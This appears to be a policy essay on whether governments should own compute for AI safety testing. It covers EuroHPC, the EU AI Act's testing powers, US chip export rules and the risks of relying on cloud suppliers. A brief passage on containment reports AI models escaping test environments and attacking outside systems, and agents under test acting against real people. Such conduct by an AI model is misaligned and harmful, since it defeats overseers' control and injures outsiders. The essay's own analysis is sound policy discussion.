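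Lockwood argues that the private sector is dealing with companies' neglect of safety, since worried employees left their firms and founded new ones with private money. This doesn't answer the economic point, because a company founded out of concern for safety still competes for customers and judges its own work. METR's reviewers later had little confidence in the safeguards of Anthropic, the best-known company of this kind, though they agreed that the current risk was low.

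Lockwood is on much firmer ground about building frontier models. Frontier models will stay proprietary unless the government prevents it, so anyone who wants to make them safer has to work with the companies. Competing with those companies just to have a model to inspect is, in Lockwood's words, "not tractable, full stop". SB 53's own definition of a frontier model allows a rough check. It sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that, so

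10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours

Training one model at the bottom of the legal category would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year and a half, or about $160 million at the contract price of March 2026. That excludes the cost of failed attempts, data and staff. The United States could afford this, but it would have to spend more on each new generation.

The best reply is that safety researchers can do a great deal without training a frontier model. Sitaraman and Pascal weaken their case unnecessarily by explicitly leaving aside the debate over open and closed models. With a few dozen chips, an institute can inspect and alter an open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier. That supports a modest public cluster, but not the publicly trained frontier models that Sitaraman and Pascal want. It also answers Lockwood's claim that a government would have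 to challenge the largest companies to get models it can examine deeply.

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal expect people with a sense of mission to work for the government for less, but Lockwood replies that no such affordable AI experts exist and that some would have to earn more than the president. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has partly disproved this by recruiting over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But AISI's staff test models and study safety, and a government that wanted to train frontier models would need a much larger team with the skills companies pay most for. CAISI, with its $15 million, cannot afford even as many staff as AISI has.

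Lockwood also accuses the paper of ignoring decades of successful partnership between government and industry. NSF and the Energy Department pay contractors to run their computing centres and pay companies to build the machines. This is a fair objection to the state doing everything itself, but a weak one to public ownership, because the government or a public university owns the machine in most of these partnerships. The two sides disagree less about who should own a supercomputer than about who should staff it and whether the state should also train the models.

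Dependence on suppliers is another concern. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that a supplier could withhold an essential service over a political disagreement, and cite Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever done this to the American government, and argues that no successful firm would risk the lasting damage. For safety testing, even a smaller refusal matters. OpenAI did not share GPT-5's reasoning text with AISI, for example, and a public data centre would not prevent that kind of refusal.

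Sitaraman and Pascal's other main proposal might do more to reduce dependence on cloud companies. They want to regulate chip makers, cloud companies and model developers like public utilities. The rules would make these firms serve all customers on equal terms and could stop one firm from operating in several of these businesses. A cloud company could not, for example, turn away a government tester to protect a developer it had invested in. If the rules worked, they would remove one of the reasons for governments to own the machines. Lockwood doubts the rules would work, because AI companies can move to countries that don't have them, whereas a power company has to stay near its customers.

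The case for letting officials handle the most dangerous models first rests on the government's experience with nuclear weapons and disease samples, and on companies' incentive to release products too early. Lockwood answers that companies guard their frontier models at least as well as classified data centres, and that the industry is not so reckless. Later events weakened that answer. By November 2026 the governor's office could cite dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. But agents under test at AISI also acted against real people and organisations that summer, so public testers have had trouble with containment too. A careful operator and a well-isolated network matter for containment, and a government can require both of a company by law.

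Lockwood's most practical objection is that a public machine could stand idle when Congress fails to pass a budget, whereas a company would never leave a data centre full of chips unused for days because its directors could not agree. If a machine the size of Isambard-AI had stopped for all 43 days of the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, it would have lost 5.6 million GPU-hours, which cost £5.3 million to buy. But national laboratories can often keep running for a while on money they already have, and Lockwood's employer, a contractor, went on paying salaries during an earlier shutdown. Cloud contracts have the same problem, since the agency needs an appropriation to pay the bill.

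## The European Union: public supercomputers and a legal power to test models

The European Union has both public AI computers and a law that can force developers to let officials test their models, the combination that California's Government Operations Agency recommended. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) owns the supercomputers, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to test models and uses it through its AI Office. Nothing published suggests that the AI Office runs its tests on EuroHPC's machines.

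### Owning a machine and dividing its time

The Commission, 37 countries and three private members sit on EuroHPC's board, according to Ducznal's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. EuroHPC owns its best-known machines, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany, and national computing centres house and run them. Its founding law, available on EUR-Lex, lets the EU pay up to half the cost of such a machine and gives it computing time in proportion. The host country, or a group of countries sharing a site, pays the rest and gets the remaining hours.

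| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU can pay | Most computing time the EU can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machines, such as JUPITER | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| Mid-range machines | EuroHPC and the host country | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% |
| Planned AI gigafactories | Companies | 17% of the cost of the computing equipment | In proportion to payment |

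EuroHPC therefore owns all of JUPITER but can allocate at most half of its hours. JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia chips, according to the encyclopedia article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. That is more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. Half of JUPITER's hours would be 103 million GPU-hours a year, over twice what all of Isambard-AI can supply.

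The founding law also has a firmer emergency clause than the British one. If the EU asks, EuroHPC's director must give direct supercomputer access to initiatives that deal with a crisis or that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. To use the clause, the AI Office would have to persuade the rest of the Commission that its tests were a security matter.

### Hours awarded, hours used and late machines

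There seems to be no published utilization figure for EuroHPC's machines as a group. According to slides by Wood (2025), EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. Some nodes contain four AI chips and others none, so the total can't be converted into GPU-hours. The total also covers time awarded rather than time used, and the two sometimes differed widely on ARCHER2. Every January, each host has to send EuroHPC's board an audit report and data on how access time was used, so the board should know how busy the machines are and what each used hour costs.

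An official evaluation, quoted in a Council of the EU document, called EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to it. This praise is for meeting objectives, and judging value for money would require an audit.

The machines take years to arrive. EuroHPC chose the site for JUPITER in 2022, and the machine started work in 2025. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque in France, as already deployed. Four months later, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives its arrival date as 2027, which is surely correct. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world that month, on a list that measures performance on the high-precision arithmetic scientists need.

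### From scientists to start-ups

EuroHPC built its first machines mainly for publicly funded research. Small companies could get free computing time for their own innovation, but ordinary commercial users had to pay market prices and together could use at most 20% of the EU's hours.

In September 2023 the Commission announced that it would open the EU's public supercomputers to AI start-ups. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) made this law the following June. It allowed EuroHPC to buy supercomputers designed for AI, upgrade older ones and appoint some hosts as "AI Factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. By July 2026 there were 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller partner sites.

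Under the 2024 regulation, only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible for time on the AI machines, a condition that Isambard-AI's access calls lack. EuroHPC could use this condition to require, for instance, that a start-up let the AI Office test any large model it trains with free hours. However, the regulation does not define "trustworthy and ethical" or appoint anyone to check compliance after a project starts. It also lists testing and evaluation among the machines' main uses, but a company checking whether its own product works would count as testing.

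### Batch queues and AI agents

On a typical supercomputer, a researcher submits a job script to a queue, requesting, say, 50 nodes for 12 hours. A scheduling program assigns the nodes to the job once 50 are free, which can take minutes or days, and takes them back when the time is up. This suits climate simulations and also AI training, which needs a fixed set of chips for a long time.

It is much less suited to running a finished model. Requests arrive unpredictably and people expect an answer within seconds, so a service needs many chips at noon and few at midnight. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems. Supercomputers give users direct access to the hardware, with little separation between users, and require knowledge of parallel programming. Most AI developers are used to cloud software, which starts and stops programs automatically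 as demand changes.

A model tester can leave hundreds of fine-tuning runs on an open-weight model waiting in a queue, but an agent test needs the model to keep answering for hours or days while the agent works in its sandbox. If the job reaches its time limit, the test stops too. In a cyber test, the agent is trying to break into computers, so it should not share a machine with other people's research unless the two are well separated. The tester could run the sandboxes on other servers and use the supercomputer only for the model, but would then have to connect the two systems safely.

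Garcia Lopez and colleagues compare three remedies. The cheapest is to put a simple web page in front of the existing queue, which makes the machine easier to use but no more flexible. A centre could instead buy separate hardware for a cloud system, but then neither the new system nor the existing one could use the other's idle chips. If a centre with 1,000 chips set aside 300 for the cloud system, and those were busy 40% of the time, an average of 180 chips (18% of the total) would stand idle even while scientists queued for the other 700.

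The paper recommends running both kinds of software on one pool of chips, with schedulers that lend each other idle capacity. Both would use the same data and the same packaged programs, and outside clouds would help serve the public. The paper's account of the problem is convincing, but its solution is hard to build, particularly where it has to isolate users from one another and move chips quickly between the two systems. One co-author works for OpenNebula, a cloud software company that would gain from the change. The *FIRST* software for research clusters already does part of this on a small scale.

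Until the large machines work this way, evaluators who need results quickly have a practical reason to rent cloud servers, as CAISI does in the United States.

### Gigafactories that companies will own

In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips for four of them and 100,000 for the other three. At those sizes, each would have three to four times as many chips as JUPITER, and all seven would have at least 600,000 in total. If 600,000 chips were like today's Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the seven sites together would match the largest known AI site of November 2026. The gigafactories are due to open about 18 months after the selection in 2027. By then, newer chips will have made them more powerful than this estimate, but the leading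 private sites will also be larger.

The plan is for €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors (DW, 2026). Most of the public money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. That leaves about €2 billion of reasonably firm public money, or 7% of the €30 billion total.

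The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) let the EU either own part of each gigafactory or commit to buying computing time from it. An earlier version of EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* left this choice to the bidders. Under the tender, the EU's biggest investment in AI computing will be a commitment to buy time on machines that companies own.

The EU gives up less than one might expect, because the regulation obtains by contract much of what an owner would want:

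- Its computing time lasts for at least five years.
- Public representatives must approve any major change in a gigafactory's ownership or purpose, and any deal with a foreign customer that might threaten EU interests.
- EuroHPC's board can write special rules for using the EU's time on security projects.

A 17% share of a 100,000-chip site would be equivalent to having 17,000 chips all year, three times as many as Isambard-AI has. In about ten weeks, that share could supply 10²⁶ operations if the chips were Blackwells, which would reach the threshold for a frontier model in California's law.

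The contract is weaker on independence. Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, points out that the tender allows the large American cloud companies to be a gigafactory's anchor customers, and that the services they run there may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. The chips will also come from America (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). An official testing an American model at a gigafactory might depend on an operator that needs the developer's cloud partner as a customer. The regulation requires conflict-of-interest safeguards for technology suppliers that join a consortium, but these do not cover companies that are only customers.

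AI safety is almost absent from the plan. The selection criteria cover technical quality, finances, energy efficiency and the effect on European industry, but do not mention safety research or computing time for model testers. The EU may give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, which evaluators could then study in depth.

The bidding has been slow. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved from 12 November to 3 December after no offers had come in. This was weak evidence of low interest, because companies still had three weeks left and little reason to submit early. In November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the two groups of sites again, to February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains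 that governments needed more time to finish their budgets. At least one group has announced plans to bid. Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other firms want to build a gigafactory in the Nordic and Baltic region.

### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

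Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself in two situations. It can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A case could go like this:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission sends a formal request for access, which must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine.
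3. Officials, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model. They can use the developer's ordinary programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. If they find serious and substantiated grounds for concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

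Article 92 does not mention model weights. Its phrase about technical means could cover them, but a developer would probably fight a request for weights in court.

The fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the $1 million maximum per violation in California's law. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing access, so a developer that blocks a test to avoid a bad result still risks a large fine.

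Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but not the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

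The power has gaps. The Act does not require an official test before a developer releases a model, whereas Britain's AISI often gets early access by agreement. A company can also keep a model out of the European market. And a developer under an order like the American one of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, could not give the Commission access without breaking American law. No evaluation under Article 92 seems to have been published yet, so nobody knows how developers will respond to a formal demand.

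### Contractors and private tests

The AI Office is buying much of its testing expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts. Five cover particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The contractors hold workshops to work out how each kind of harm might happen and how much risk is too much, then build tests for that harm. Under the European Commission's tender notice for AI safety assistance, the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission.

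FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. One partner, SecureBio, also has a contract with CAISI for biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). The American and European governments can both benefit from what SecureBio learns, but both are also exposed to anything it overlooks.

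If all six contracts last three years, they will cost about €3 million a year, less than a quarter of CAISI's small budget. The AI Office also pays its own staff, so this is only part of its spending. The EU has committed 110 times the value of the whole tender to gigafactories.

Neither the tender nor the contractors' announcements mention a supercomputer, and there is no public sign that EuroHPC has reserved time for the AI Office. The office doesn't need a supercomputer for most of this work. If it wants public compute, EuroHPC's rules already let public bodies use the EU's share of computing time for free, and the Commission sits on the board that decides how to allocate that time.

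### Losing the machines or losing the law

If EuroHPC closed its machines to the AI Office, the office would have to rent chips to fine-tune open-weight models, and in a shortage it might not find enough. Its tests of closed models would continue as before. Universities and start-ups, including any that study AI safety, would suffer far more if they also lost access, but most of them would lose only research capacity.

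If the Commission lost its legal power instead, it would have to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. That might work quite well, as it has for AISI, but OpenAI did not give AISI GPT-5's reasoning text even though AISI had a large technical staff and an early start. The Commission's legal power lets it demand a missing record and fine a company that withholds it.

The Act also affects developers before anyone uses Article 92. Most leading developers have signed an EU code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that accept the code's safety chapter must send the AI Office a report on the risks of each new model the chapter covers. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, whereas a voluntary testing programme cannot compel a company that stays out.

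So losing the legal power to test models would hurt AI safety more than losing the supercomputers, provided the AI Office has enough skilled people to use that power. Without staff who can tell a good safety test from a poor one, the office could demand access to models but would mostly collect documents.

Public supercomputers could still help the AI Office enforce the Act. At the 40% training efficiency assumed earlier, a model would cross the Act's 10²⁵ threshold after about 7 million GPU-hours, or 12 days on all of JUPITER. Nobody could use that much of a public machine without applying for it, so EuroHPC could warn the AI Office before the training run began. The leading developers train their models elsewhere, but a European start-up with a large grant might well cross the threshold.

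The AI Office would also need a computer if it ever obtained a closed model's weights. JUPITER has ample room for them, but a shared machine with weak barriers between users would be a poor place to store one of a company's most valuable secrets. A secure cluster of 200 chips would be safer and would cost £2.2 million a year, nearly as much as the office's outside testing contracts.

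## Export licences and cloud rules: control over computers the state does not own

The European Commission's power to demand a test applies to the companies that develop models. Governments can also regulate the chips and data centres those companies use, whoever owns them. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies. It did not have to buy any of the data centres to do this. One Chinese developer reportedly expects its major releases to come half as often if it loses access to them. Few other governments could do the same, and most get their own chips from the United States, which could cut off their supply.

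### Why chips are easier to regulate than models

Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost for free, but a chip is a physical object. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build the theory of compute governance on this difference. They give four reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than the other things a developer needs:

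- Governments can detect it, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- A seller can refuse to hand over a chip and an owner can lock users out, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
- It is easy to measure, and cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill their customers.
- Few companies can make it. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

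According to Sastry and colleagues, rules on compute could enable governments to know who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influence which systems people build by changing who gets computing power (allocation), and respond when someone breaks a rule (enforcement).

The theory works best for large training runs. It is much less useful against a small group running an open-weight model on a few dozen chips, or against a specialised model that is dangerous despite needing little compute. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would bind, and the authors did not agree on which of the paper's proposals would be desirable.

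### Which of the three needs public machines

A government does not need to own computers to learn who has them and how they are used. It can estimate from public information who has enough chips to train a frontier model, or require cloud companies and developers to report large clusters and training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI introduced reporting duties like these, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government could also keep an international register of chips. Even crude monitoring can reveal something about how customers use a data centre, because answering users' requests needs constant internet traffic, while training mostly reads data stored nearby. A regulator that collected all this information would also hold a detailed picture of developers' plans, which Sastry and colleagues warn would be very attractive to spies.

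Enforcement does not require publicly owned computers either. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between chips so that buyers cannot combine them into a large training cluster, requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, and building chips that an authority could restrict remotely. These measures would depend on chip makers and the law. The state can stop any job on its own supercomputer, but a developer who wanted to break a safety rule would train somewhere else.

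The strongest case for public ownership is in allocation. Sastry and colleagues call government supercomputers and NAIRR "perhaps the paradigmatic examples" of allocation. They connect it to safety through differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. As algorithms and chips improve, people will be able to get today's most dangerous capabilities from hardware too small and common to regulate. A government can prepare for that by giving researchers time on large machines now, for instance to find and repair flaws in hospital software.

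A government can give researchers computing time without owning the chips. NAIRR, for example, relies on other organisations' machines and donated credits. A government could also give researchers money, which many economists prefer to help in kind. In a chip shortage, though, a grant may not buy any chips, while a government that owns them can still allocate computing hours and take them back in an emergency. Ownership alone does not ensure that safety research gets priority. Isambard-AI's recent large calls offered millions of hours without naming safety as a priority.

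Export controls also let a state allocate chips without owning any, by denying them to some buyers.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule only partly closes this gap.

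The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips, not the cloud service. It requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into an overseas data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even if somebody else bought the chips. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

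Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that work together as one system count as a single data centre. In a year, 760 H100s could supply 6.7 million GPU-hours, nearly enough to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only a tenth of what is needed to train one at California's threshold for a frontier model. They could also hold ten copies of Kimi K3, Moonshot's large open-weight model. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models abroad, but a small one to running or fine-tuning a finished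 model.

A second part of the rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

### Who checks the customers

BIS leaves much of the checking to companies. Data centres, chip makers and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. Officials then consider licence applications case by case. A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should worry any operator that will want the next generation of chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions,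 new licence requirements and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

Lenders have also begun to apply pressure. Citi and JPMorgan put American chip export terms into a loan for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). The risk of not being repaid gives banks a good reason to ask who is using the chips.

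These checks depend on the information companies can get. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of a case where an intermediary called Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. A landlord or chip seller might know only the intermediary. The rule applies to people who have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so honest ignorance could be a defence, and there may be many disputes over what an operator should have known. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

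The rule's stated aim is to stop foreign states from using AI for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. This overlaps with AI safety, but the rule treats careful and careless Chinese developers alike and does not require either to test their models. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider exports of some advanced chips to China if the exporter met conditions that included independent testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. BIS could in principle also require a safety test of any large model that a developer trains on licensed chips. This would let it use export licences to bargain for safety, though it has shown no sign of planning to do so.

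### What Moonshot expects

Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times reports, citing people familiar with the company, that Moonshot expected this interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, so the company is more exposed than one with its own data centres.

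This is a forecast from unnamed people, reported a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot might still get licences through its suppliers, find chips in China or train more efficiently. The same news report describes a delay at Z.ai, but this is a poor measure of the rule's effect because the company had already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source attributed the missed release partly to American developers' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

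If Moonshot released models less often, defenders would have more time. Suppose each model is six months behind the best closed ones when it comes out. The gap then grows until the next release, so it averages nine months if Moonshot releases a model every six months and a year if it releases one every twelve. The slower schedule would give hospitals and banks about three more months, on average, to repair flaws that the best closed models can find. The gain would be smaller if other developers of open-weight models kept up their pace.

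In the longer term, export controls could weaken American leverage. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls encourage the excluded side to build its own supply. If Chinese developers moved to Chinese chips, American officials could no longer withhold the hardware and would find it much harder to see who was using it.

Even so, no public supercomputer could have had this effect on Moonshot. The United States gets this leverage from its position in the supply chain, and the British government could not stop a chip sale between California and Malaysia. It could still require data centres in Britain to identify their customers and report large training runs. That would help it see how those machines are used, for far less than the £225 million it paid for Isambard-AI.

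### Owning a machine and controlling it

The November rule also affects public bodies that want to own chips. A university in Singapore or Brazil would generally need an American licence for a new machine, while an American cloud company in the same city would not need one if it met the reporting terms. In those countries, the rule makes it easier to rent chips from an American company than to own them. The US Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

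A government may still depend on others after its machines have arrived. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal sovereignty, which includes formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to change, check that the change is safe and carry it out. Cruzes works for the network equipment company Ciena but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, and it heavily emphasises networks and automation. The distinction is useful anyway, because a government can own every chip in a building and still rely on the vendor to keep them working.

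An AI supercomputer needs spare parts that often come from one supplier. Its chips will not run low-level software without the manufacturer's digital signature, so the owner's engineers cannot simply write a replacement. Some other software may need a paid licence, and whoever holds the administrators' passwords and encryption keys can lock everybody else out. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory retired its Sierra supercomputer partly for lack of parts and software support, although the US government owned the machine.

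The supplier's government may also claim a say in how chips are used. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance on chips for companies with Chinese parents, including companies based outside China. It said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define the term. Although the guidance was not about public supercomputers in allied countries, it shows that American officials believe they can permit or forbid the use and repair of chips abroad after the sale.

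| Event | Government that rents | Government that owns |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company ends the service | Work stops, and moving the data takes time | Work continues |
| The vendor stops repairs and updates | The cloud company has to solve the problem | The machine slowly loses chips and becomes less secure |
| The supplier's country refuses new licences | Growth depends on the chips the cloud company already has | The old machine runs, but the state cannot replace it |
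| A developer refuses access to a closed model | Tests of that model stop | Tests of that model stop |

The main benefit of owning compute is that a loss of supply takes effect slowly. If 5% of a machine's chips failed each year and no replacements came, it would still have 86% of them after three years, whereas a renter could lose all access in a day. This advantage would shrink if chip makers adopted the remote controls that Sastry and colleagues discuss, because a foreign authority could then restrict a chip in a government building as easily as one in a cloud data centre.

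### Public bodies that lost a service

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because of how the unit was using them. *The Guardian* and its partners had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Many people thought Microsoft was right, but a private company had still decided what a government could do with computers it rented.

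AI testers' legitimate work can look like misuse because they remove models' safeguards, ask about biological weapons and let agents attack simulated networks. An institute with its own cluster needs only the state's permission to do this. A cloud company's ordinary terms may forbid some of it, so an institute that rents computers needs the company's written permission, which the company could refuse to renew.

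A supplier may also act because of its own government. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Losing one official's email is much less serious than losing a data centre, but the same kind of sanctions could stop American companies from supplying computing power.

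These cases are the best argument against relying entirely on rented compute. They partly answer Lockwood's doubt that a successful technology company would risk withholding a service from a government, although Lockwood was writing about the American government, which was not the customer in any of them. For other governments, the risk of a cut-off is real but probably small in any one year. A cut-off would do the most damage just after the release of a dangerous open-weight model, when an institute had urgent tests to run.

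### Contracts, second suppliers and emergency powers

A government that rents compute can protect itself in other ways. Its contract can reserve a fixed number of chips, allow safety testing, and require several months' notice before the company ends the service. The government can also hold the encryption keys and keep its own copies of the data. None of this would stop a company from obeying its own country's sanctions, and a court might award compensation only long after urgent tests were due.

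A second supplier helps if the first one objects to the work or goes bankrupt. After Microsoft's decision, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon. But two American companies would have to obey the same American order, so the second supplier should be under a different government. That supplier would probably still use Nvidia chips, though chips already installed could keep working for some time.

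Testing is easier to move than most government computing. Cruzes rates training as the hardest AI work to move, because thousands of chips have to work closely together, and rates running a finished model as easier. An institute could copy Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes of weights to another data centre in about 75 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. It would also have to set up its software and security there, but it could practise this in advance.

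Governments also have emergency powers. The Defense Production Act lets the US president make companies fill orders needed for national defence before other orders. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers requisition property in a serious emergency, under regulations that last for up to 30 days. These powers could free up chips faster than buying new ones. They do not cover data centres in other countries, and a government that seized one at home would still need the company's engineers to run it.

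Protection through contracts can cost more than ownership. At the March 2026 price, a one-year contract for 200 H100s would cost £3.1 million, and duplicating it in full with a second company would bring the total to £6.2 million. At Isambard-AI's costs, owning 200 chips would cost £2.2 million a year. A small buyer would pay more per chip than Isambard-AI, but probably not three times as much.

The first few hundred chips also buy far more independence than the next few thousand. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, represent this in a simple model. If a country spends *x* on computing power, its capacity *C*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

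C = 1 − e^(−ax)

where *a* measures how well the country turns money into usable capacity. If *a* is 1 and *x* is in units of £10 million, the first £10 million brings capacity to 63%, the second adds 23 percentage points and the third only 9. These values are purely illustrative, but an institute's needs do follow a similar pattern. With 200 chips it can hold two copies of the largest open-weight models and alter smaller ones. Thousands more would mainly let it run more experiments at once.

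In the same model, a country's control over AI models depends partly on its computing capacity multiplied by its data capacity, so a country that buys only chips gains little control. Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, say India risks having "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes", because it still depends on foreign chip designs and has no coordinated way to govern models after their release.

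The risk of a cut-off therefore justifies a small cluster that a testing institute owns and runs, with a cloud account for busy weeks, but not a national supercomputer for safety testing alone. The institute could also buy 20 spare chips at the start, for about £830,000 at Isambard-AI's price. If 5% of the cluster's 200 chips failed each year, the spares would keep it at full strength for two years without help from the supplier.
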